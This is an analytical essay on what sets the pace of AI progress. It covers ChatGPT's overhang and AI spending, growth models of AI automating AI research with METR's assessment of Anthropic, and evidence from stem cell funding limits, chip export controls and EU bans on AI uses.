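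Christiano's other defence was the overhang argument. An overhang is a gap between what people could do with existing technology and what they are doing. If nobody had used RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and spent less on them. Meanwhile, computers would have kept getting cheaper. Once people noticed the models' potential, they would have increased spending very quickly, and progress would have been more abrupt. He thought this would cancel most of the benefit of going slower at first.

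Suppose a milestone needs a training run that costs $8 billion. With ChatGPT, developers spend $1 billion on their largest run in the first year, then $2 billion, $4 billion and $8 billion, and reach the milestone in the fourth year. Without it, they stay at $1 billion for a second year. If spending then doubles annually, they reach the milestone in the fifth year, still a year late. If investors instead realise what they have missed and spend $3 billion in the third year and $8 billion in the fourth, there is no delay, but spending roughly triples in each of those two years instead of doubling.

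The second outcome requires spare capacity. Investors can change their minds in a week, but a chip factory or a power station takes years to build. ChatGPT increased demand for AI chips, and manufacturers expanded in response. Without that demand, there would have been fewer chips to buy when investors later became interested, so they could not have caught up completely. Catching up is more plausible after a delay of a few months, because manufacturers' plans would hardly have changed in that time. A delay of several years would probably leave a lasting gap.

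Conjecture objects that removing an overhang does not clearly differ from discovering a new capability, since both make AI systems able to do more, sooner. This is right about the immediate effect, and Christiano doesn't deny it. They disagree about how much of the delay from holding back such work would last. Christiano also had a reason to prefer early progress that was unrelated to pace. He expected most useful safety research to happen when researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones, and he wanted capabilities to increase gradually toward that level.

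### What happened to the money

Since 2023, spending on AI has grown far beyond anything discussed in the exchange. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested roughly $150 billion a year in buildings and equipment in 2022 and 2023. In 2025 they spent about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Fortune reported in October, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, that they planned to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026. Not all of this is for AI, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

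ChatGPT may have affected spending in its first year even though the 2023 total was flat, because the companies were moving money between uses. Amazon, for instance, was spending less on warehouses, while sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold across the industry. The timing fits ChatGPT's release well, but it fits GPT-4's almost as well, and no simple comparison can separate the effects of two products that came out 15 weeks apart.

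Beside an increase of almost $600 billion a year, $10 billion looks tiny. However, it would be a mistake to conclude that ChatGPT's effect on timelines was much larger than Habryka and Christiano thought. Spending is growing so fast that even a short shift in the whole boom is worth a great deal of money. At the growth rate between 2025 and 2026, about 80%, starting the boom later would have reduced the four companies' spending in 2026 by these amounts:

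| Delay to the whole boom | Reduction in 2026 spending |
|---|---|
| 1 week | $8 billion |
| 4 weeks | $33 billion |
| 8 weeks | $64 billion |
| 16 weeks | $123 billion |

A four-week shift would therefore mean that ChatGPT added about $33 billion of spending in 2026 alone. The $10 billion figure was very likely too low for the long run, but the estimate of one to four weeks could still be right. This is another reason to follow Christiano's advice and ask how much earlier the spending happened.

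Products lead to more compute in two main ways: customers pay for them, and investors see those customers and expect many more. Anthropic's accounts show both. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the current rate, so the commitments make sense only if sales keep growing quickly. Expectations play a large part for the established companies too. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) says the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they are spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

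Serving customers uses some of this compute, and Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* discusses whether having a billion users might be a disadvantage. Despite its sales, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

ChatGPT probably explains little of the recent growth. Anthropic, a competitor of ChatGPT's maker, increased its revenue twelvefold in a year that began almost three years after ChatGPT came out. Customers were paying for what the newer models could do, and most of that ability came from later research and larger training runs. ChatGPT may have started the cycle of better models, higher sales and more compute a few months early, but the cycle continued because each generation of models was worth more to customers than the last.

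The market for language models as a whole has probably sped up AI far more than ChatGPT's early arrival did. If nobody had been able to sell access to language models, the four companies might still be investing about $150 billion a year, a fifth of their plans for 2026. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so developers with a fifth of today's compute would be roughly where they were a year ago. But spending on AI has grown faster than total capital spending. If it has risen 25-fold since 2022, the same reasoning puts developers two years back, and the gap would keep widening as long as their spending grew more slowly than it really has. The true delay would be smaller, because some investors would have paid for AGI research without any products to sell.

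## What changes when the application is AI research itself?

ChatGPT affected the pace of AI mainly by attracting money. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision, attract money too, but AI companies also use them to build the next generation of models. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, uses the term AI R&D automation for any use of AI that speeds up the research and engineering behind better AI. Some observers expect this automation to lead to fully automated research and very fast progress, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

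An AI company that gives coding agents to its own researchers is trying to speed up AI progress in general, whereas for the maker of a negotiation tool any such effect is a by-product. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that getting AI to improve AI is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. It adds that no system can yet design and build its own successor unaided, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

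### How the loop works

A better algorithm makes the next model more capable for the same training compute. That model then does more of the research, so the next improvement arrives sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which makes later ones harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the outcome as a balance between these two effects.

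Economists express both in an equation from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Let R be research effort, which combines people, compute for experiments and AI agents. The improvement per year is

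dA/dt = R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, R<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more research effort to keep progress steady.

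Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ and β are both 1, that a company never adds people or chips, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each doubling makes the next one twice as hard. It also produces a better model, which may raise research effort:

| | No help from AI | A loop that fades | A loop that accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort after each doubling | Unchanged | 1.41 times higher | 2.83 times higher |
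| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 24 months | 17 months | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling | 48 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 96 months | 34 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth doubling | 192 months | 48 months | 3 months |

In the middle column, AI cuts the time for five doublings from 31 years to 11, but its help grows more slowly than the difficulty. In the last column, its help grows faster than the difficulty. Taken literally, the equation then implies infinitely many doublings within about 41 months, so some other limit has to slow progress before then.

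The dividing line is a doubling of effort for each doubling of efficiency. We can call the loop's strength 1 at that point, which makes it 0.5 and 1.5 in the two examples. Cunningham and colleagues call anything above 1 a self-sustaining acceleration, because it needs no extra people or chips from outside.

A loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress at a real company, which keeps adding both. If those inputs grow steadily and λ equals β, the equation implies that capability eventually improves 1/(1 − strength) times as fast as it would without the loop. A strength of 0.2 makes improvement 25% faster, and a strength of 0.5 doubles the pace. So AI can have doubled the pace of research even if the loop would fade on its own.

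### How strong is it?

In a rough estimate from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about threefold a year, which matches the assumption that λ equals β. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A 2.7-fold rise in efficiency is worth about 6.5 points on that scale. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must also raise research effort 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point.

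They compared this with reports from Anthropic's staff. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside the company's coding agent, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

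Nine divided by 15 gives a strength of 0.6, which would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also covers only people's work, and research needs chips too, so total research effort rises by less. However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, and the most recent points may have been worth more than the early ones. The estimate is good enough to reject the idea that the loop is negligible, but not to determine how far the strength is from 1 now.

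### METR's look inside Anthropic

The best direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on data from inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use the models for free.

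Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of what it saw. This included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, and spending on AI agents. METR also read internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done by itself, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

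METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

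This result depends on choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The 1.4 figure may be more relevant to the pace of AI as a whole.

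METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and rarely makes a whole contribution on its own.

Staff gave much bigger numbers for their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and the answers described individual speed rather than the company's overall speed.

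The 80% figure allows a rough calculation of the time saved. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help, and would have needed 20 months to do what it did in 12:

| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Pace without AI's help | Time saved in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 3 months |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 8 months |
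| 3 times | 1.4 times | 14 months |

This assumes that AI helped as much all year as it did in October, so the true savings were probably smaller. The estimate also covers only one company and tasks that are easy to check. Still, ChatGPT's release probably brought AGI forward just once, by two weeks to three months. If METR is even roughly right, using AI for AI research could save a leading developer more than that every year.

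The estimate deserves to be taken seriously because most of the METR team changed their minds after seeing the data. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. The team still disagree among themselves. METR also warns that the index favours tasks with checkable answers and that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, both of which would make the acceleration look too large. The estimate could also be too low if automation is still spreading to more research tasks.

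### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could only disclose that this had happened and which conclusions depended on it. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for judging whether the acceleration will continue.

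In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that details of the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

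Secrecy also affects the pace of progress. Google published the transformer, but if Anthropic's agents find a training method and the company hides it, the spillover could be huge within Anthropic but only modest across the field.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, an outside group with access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, also compared it with the public version and found that the public one understated the acceleration.

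### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's safety policy requires further precautions when AI doubles the pace of progress from a reference level, whether the company observes this or expects it. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* compares two filings Anthropic made to the American securities regulator. On 2 November the company said it might be near this threshold. On 10 November it said it was treating the threshold as met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

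This is more cautious than METR's conclusion, published five days earlier, but the two may be compatible. On METR's central figures, the total pace has doubled, but AI's help accounts only for the rise from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic had therefore observed a doubling by October if the total counts, but not quite if AI alone has to double the pace. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

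Many people inside the company expect much more automation. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), another Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. But full automation would not guarantee ever faster progress. In the equation, a laboratory staffed entirely by AI still slows down if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the AI improves.

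### Better algorithms can wait for compute

The simple version of the loop assumes that a better algorithm makes the next model better straight away. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is often wrong, because the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with training compute. Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean with two extreme formulas. In the usual one, capability is efficiency multiplied by training compute, A × T. In the other, it is

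C = min(A, T) × T

so that efficiency above the level of compute has no effect. Suppose A and T are both 10. Both formulas give a capability of 100. Now suppose that automated researchers raise A to 1,000 while T stays at 10. The first formula gives 10,000, but the second still gives 100. The better algorithms are real, but nobody can benefit from them until they have more chips. Once T reaches 100, the second formula gives 10,000.

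The truth probably lies somewhere between the two. Cunningham and colleagues raise a good objection to the pessimistic one. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and looked for such methods. If compute stopped growing, developers could direct their agents towards methods that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. Past discoveries would then be a poor guide to what automated research could find.

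Research also uses compute before the final training run. By one estimate, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If agents propose ten times as many ideas but the company can test only twice as many, most of the extra ideas will wait. Economists have tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, but they haven't found a clear answer.

METR has also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Each further 1% of speed costs about $2,500 when people do the work. Agents found their first improvements for much less, but gained almost nothing more after a few thousand dollars per run. This fits an "apple-picking" account of AI research, in which agents quickly find the easy improvements but can't find the hard ones. The published comparison uses a single agent run, and newer models may make more progress.

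METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It says it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more. The finding deserves more weight in forecasts for 2027 than a simplified formula, but it offers little guidance for a decade in which electricity, capital or chip supply might grow more slowly.

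### The tasks left for people

A second limit comes from the parts of research that AI can't do. In Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones models research as a large set of tasks that all contribute to one result. AI can do a share γ of them, at a cost of a for each unit of work, and people do the rest at a cost of h. For a budget D, the rate of progress is proportional to

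D / [γa<sup>p</sup> + (1 − γ)h<sup>p</sup>]<sup>1/p</sup>

The exponent p, between 0 and 1, measures how severe the bottlenecks are. At 1, the tasks are like the steps of a recipe, and doing one brilliantly doesn't compensate for leaving another undone. At lower values, doing more of the cheap tasks can partly make up for doing less of the expensive ones. The table starts from a position in which AI and people cost the same, and shows how many times faster research becomes as AI gets cheaper or better:

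| Share of tasks AI can do | Bottlenecks | AI 10 times cheaper | AI 100 times cheaper | AI free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Strict (p = 1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 50% | Looser (p = 0.5) | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | Strict (p = 1) | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 90% | Looser (p = 0.5) | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |

If people still do half the tasks, the gain from AI stays finite no matter how good it becomes at the other half. Extending AI to more tasks eventually matters far more than improving it at the ones it already does. Jones also derives that, for small improvements, the percentage gain in the rate of progress equals the percentage gain in AI's productivity multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to machines. If that share is 20%, a 10% gain in AI's productivity speeds up research by about 2%.

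The model can reconcile Anthropic's very different numbers. With strict bottlenecks, a 12-fold gain on tasks that make up 44% of the cost of research makes research as a whole about 1.7 times faster, which is what METR's central figures imply for AI's contribution. Staff could therefore be right about their own tasks even if the company gained far less. Nobody has published the real share, so this shows only that the figures can be consistent.

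Readers of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa on Anthropic's coding figures made a similar point about software. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But if half their time had previously gone to other necessary work, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work as before, no coding tool could have more than doubled their output. So the engineers must have cut the other work too, or much of the extra code needs less of it and may be worth less. One reader described testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often, but with less effort.

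AI's role in research may expand beyond coding. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. If choosing what to try next is the bottleneck, that improvement could matter more than doubling the amount of code again.

### Will it find new paradigms?

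AI probably speeds up some kinds of research more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, than in designing new architectures, where a fair test may need a large training run. This could produce a temporary spurt. If two parts of training each use half the compute, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls by 45%, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Even if that part needed no compute, the gain would only rise to 2-fold. Likewise, if the low-level code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's capacity, the best possible code can only double the model's speed.

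If so, AI R&D automation will refine today's paradigm faster than it produces the next one. It may also make the next one harder to establish. A rival to the transformer would have to beat a design that many AI agents improve every week, and the advantage that the transformer gains from earlier adopters, as in Arthur's model, would grow faster than before.

The opposite could also happen, because a small team with an unusual idea can now use coding agents to build and test it without hiring 30 engineers. This makes it cheaper to seriously test neglected paradigms. Cunningham and colleagues add that agents pursuing benchmark scores might discover something much more general, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. We don't know which tendency is stronger at the leading companies, because we would need a list of what their agents have discovered, and Anthropic has redacted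 what is driving its speedup.

### Whose win is it?

By the definitions used so far, AI research is an application, and it best supports the view that applications set the pace. In the break-even calculation in "What do economic models of innovation predict?", a dollar spent on an application beats a dollar spent on methods if the spillover rate, s, exceeds 1, even without any revenue. In an invented example, a developer spends $2 billion a year on research and $200 million on adapting its model to help. If this makes research 30% more productive, the gain is worth $600 million of research, so s is 3. No other kind of product in this comparison has spillovers nearly that large.

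But that is an average. The next $200 million might add only 3%, worth $60 million, which would make s 0.3. Leading developers already have strong reasons to spend heavily on such tools, so an outside donor would probably find the best opportunities taken. The tools also still bring in revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Because customers buy coding agents and researchers use them, the agents contribute both money for compute and better algorithms to the loop.

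The case for paradigms is that research agents work only because of the general models they are built on. In 1985, engineers who wanted an automated researcher would have had to write down its knowledge rule by rule. Today, a better pretrained model makes a better research assistant even before anyone adapts it. The loop also amplifies improvements to the underlying methods just as it does improvements to the agent, like the two-way loop in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. A strong loop therefore increases the importance of both paradigms and applications, so we can't tell from its strength which matters more.

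When a leading developer trains a coding agent, it improves a method and an application at once, and the agent now also works on the methods for its successor. Dividing credit for the resulting progress between paradigm and application may no longer be useful there, because the split would depend mostly on how the two were defined.

The distinction still works for other applications, such as robotaxis and negotiation tools, which have not become inputs to AI research as coding agents have. One way to judge whether a product will change the pace of AI is now to ask whether AI researchers will use it, and for how much of their work. A tool for checking mathematical proofs might affect that pace more than a far more popular shopping assistant. The same question matters to legislators who want to restrict AI that does AI research (see "What happens when a method, an input or a use is restricted?"),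 because the coding agent an AI laboratory uses may be almost identical to the one a bank buys.

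## What happens when a method, an input or a use is restricted?

A government that wants to slow AI, or one kind of it, can restrict a method, an input such as computer chips, or a use. How much this slows progress depends on how much work stops, how much moves elsewhere and how long the move takes. No major country has outlawed an AI paradigm, so the best evidence about restricting methods comes from biology.

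### Stem cells after 2001

In 1998 James Thomson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. The policy didn't restrict private or state money.

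In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated the effect on American research. They counted the yearly citations to 16 important early papers on these cells, as a sign of how much work built on them. To account for other countries' growing share of science, they used research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes, as a comparison group. American scientists had pioneered both fields in the same year, biologists thought them about equally important, and a stem cell laboratory couldn't easily switch to RNA interference.

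Suppose American and foreign papers on RNA interference both double after the policy, and foreign stem cell papers also double, but American ones rise by only a fifth. American stem cell research would then be 40% below the level the comparison predicts. With a more careful version of this method, Furman and colleagues found an overall American shortfall of 35 to 40%. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007, and in 2007 itself it was too small to distinguish from zero.

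American research was already 51% short in 2001. The new administration had frozen the grant applications invited by the National Institutes of Health, and nobody knew what rules would follow. That is a likelier cause than the August announcement, which came too late to explain most of the shortfall because a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Uncertainty about a restriction may slow research about as much as the restriction itself.

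The recovery came mainly through non-federal money and work with foreign partners. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities almost fully recovered after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its researchers had to keep this work physically separate from anything that used federal money, a separation that a poorer university could hardly have afforded. Americans' papers with foreign partners fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

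Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded instead that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found that Americans had contributed to 34%, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference.

The two results conflict less than they seem. Researchers published only 42 papers on the subject in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so a share calculated over the whole period mostly reflects the later years, when American research had recovered. Vakili and colleagues also saw an early lag. They give more of the credit for the recovery to the states, which provided $250 million in 2007 alone, but the first state grants arrived in December 2005, after the recovery had begun. Private money and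 foreign partners probably started the recovery, and the states then kept it going.

Annual output can recover without making up for the work lost earlier. If each year counts equally, the shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 add up to nearly three years of American work. Americans wrote about half the papers in this count before 2001, so if the rest of the world had carried on as before, the whole field would have lost about 1.4 years of work over those seven years. The true loss was probably smaller. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave them a chance to make their mark, and any extra work they did would have filled part of the gap while making the American shortfall look larger.

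Stricter rules had a larger and more lasting effect. In countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy, law or custom constrained the research itself, not just its funding. Scientists there contributed 11% of the world's papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 25% of those on RNA interference. Some of this gap may reflect public attitudes that would have discouraged the work even without a law. Still, the gap suggests that a ban on a method is much harder to get around than a ban on one source of funding.

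The American policy is therefore a poor guide to what a ban on an AI paradigm would do. Companies pay for most work on large transformers, so ending government grants would have little effect on it. An outright ban in one country would slow work there, but it would also give researchers elsewhere a reason to expand. A ban can also encourage alternatives. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, without using embryos. A count of citations to the older papers captures little of the value of such a new method, so it could make a restriction look more harmful to the wider field than it was.

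### Chips

In October 2022 the United States introduced broad limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a company with less compute finds it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve users. The same chips can be used to test a new network design or answer customers' questions, so a shortage holds back paradigms and applications together. We therefore can't learn from the controls which of the two matters more, though we can learn something about how much AI slows down when compute is scarce.

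Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Recent estimates disagree about the trend. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that American government evaluators tested one of the same models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests adding about two months to estimates based on release dates, because American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release their best models.

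These lags are surprisingly short, given that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose work ChinaTalk discusses, estimates that a gap of this size should produce a lag of about 13 months.

We can roughly reproduce that figure. Suppose that each year developers use five times as much training compute and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. A laboratory with the same algorithms but a sixteenth of their compute needs a little over 12 months to reach their current level. By the same arithmetic, a rule that permanently halved every leading developer's compute would set them back by only about three months. The real delay would be longer, because developers also need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

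Chinese laboratories have partly made up for the shortage through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger American models. The Institute for Progress estimates that this recovers about six and a half of the 13 months. In ChinaTalk's view, followers gain even more, because they can also copy proven techniques and buy older training data at a fraction of the price.

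Distillation probably doesn't fully explain the progress of Chinese AI labs. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also see other reasons for the progress. In July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, which has about 300 employees, released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best Western ones. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes a Google DeepMind employee who says Moonshot built its own software, Mooncake, because it didn't have enough chips. It also quotes a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind who thinks distillation alone could not have produced such results.

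A shortage of compute may well make researchers use it more carefully, but this helps them catch up only if their rivals don't benefit equally. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, and an American company that adopts one gets the same saving on a much larger budget. Epoch AI adds that companies with plenty of compute can test more ideas, pay researchers more and benefit more from methods that improve with scale. The restriction may therefore have made AI research slightly more efficient worldwide without much changing the gap between China and the United States.

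The chip controls may also have helped Chinese methods spread. OpenAI's Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thinks Chinese companies give away their models partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. If he is right, the controls hurt these companies' applications but encouraged them to share their technology.

The controls probably caused only part of the lag, because Chinese companies would likely have had less compute anyway. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose that without the controls they would have had a quarter of the American compute instead of a sixteenth. By the calculation above, their lag would have been about six months instead of 12, so the controls would account for half of it. Distillation would have recovered some of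 that half, so three to six months is a reasonable guess for the controls' effect, but it depends heavily on the assumed fourfold gap.

Chips have been harder to replace than federal grants were. A donor with $50 million could replace a laboratory's lost grants within a couple of years, but nobody can build an advanced chip industry that fast. More than four years after the export controls began, Chinese companies still depend partly on foreign chips, which they rent abroad or smuggle. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because the controls also limit the equipment it needs. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models' lag could grow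 to as much as nine months as the controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

This doesn't mean the controls slowed AI as a whole. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, so a milestone that depends on the leading companies would probably have arrived at about the same time without the controls. A restriction on compute would slow the frontier only if it applied to those companies.

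### Bans on uses

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited several uses of AI since February 2025. They include scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, inferring workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. Police can use live facial recognition in public places only under narrow exceptions. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market.

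With those exemptions, the prohibitions could slow general AI research mainly by reducing developers' revenue. Suppose that a banned use provides 1% of all AI revenue, that customers don't spend the money on other AI products, and that developers cut compute by 1% as a result. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, they would reach each level of capability a little over a day later. The delay would be longer if the ban also removed useful data or discouraged talented people from entering the field.

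Facial recognition probably has few new methods and little data to offer the rest of AI. It benefited from the advance in image recognition that followed AlexNet, a neural network trained on photographs of many kinds of things. If a police force stops using facial recognition, image recognition methods lose one customer, but hospitals, factories and robot makers still have reasons to improve them.

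Company leaders have predicted larger effects. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. He may be right about facial recognition, since a company that can't sell a product has less reason to improve it. But that doesn't mean the rest of AI would suffer, and as the head of Facebook, he had an obvious interest in lighter rules.

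The security company Recorded Future (2025) judges that China's own AI rules probably delay products for the public but are unlikely to impede advances at the frontier. We would expect this if developers can keep improving a model while they wait for permission to release it. However, this is an analyst's judgement, and the effect of the rules would be hard to isolate because Chinese developers face so many other constraints.

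Researchers could measure the effect of banning a use much as Furman and colleagues studied stem cell research. They could take important papers on facial recognition, count the later work that built on them in places with and without bans, and compare this with a similar area of image recognition that no ban affected. To detect spillovers, they would also have to check whether progress on general image recognition methods slowed. The AI Act would be a difficult case because it also places duties on developers of general-purpose models. A fall in European research after 2025 could be due to those duties, or to a shortage of investment, rather than to the bans on particular uses.

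A narrow ban could have a wider effect if investors took it as a sign of more to come. American stem cell work dropped in 2001 before the new policy could have had much effect, which shows that this is possible. But a biologist who needed a federal grant had little choice but to wait, whereas an AI company that loses one use can still sell its technology for hundreds of others.

### Is it easier to speed up than to slow down?

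Forethought expects restricting a technology to be harder than supporting one. A funder who wants to speed up a useful application can simply start, and almost everyone will welcome the result. Somebody who wants to slow down a technology has to persuade everyone capable of developing it, because a breakthrough by any one of them would defeat the effort. If one investor or company holds back, another has a reason to take its place. Trying to stop projects also makes enemies of people whose cooperation might be useful later.

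Speeding up is easier to begin than restricting, but its effect may last no longer. Forethought warns that if a donor pays for a tool that a company would have built anyway, the company may build something else, and progress returns to its earlier course once the donations stop. A donor's best prospects are useful tools that the market neglects, or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments that must wait for living things to grow.

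The strength of the argument about substitution depends on who controls what developers need. American stem cell researchers replaced most of their lost support because many donors, states and foreign laboratories could help. Chinese AI companies have found it much harder to replace chips that only a few factories can make. Forethought's warning is convincing for the local attempts to discourage investors or developers that it addresses, but less convincing for a government that controls access to a scarce input, or for an agreement among the few companies able to train the largest models.

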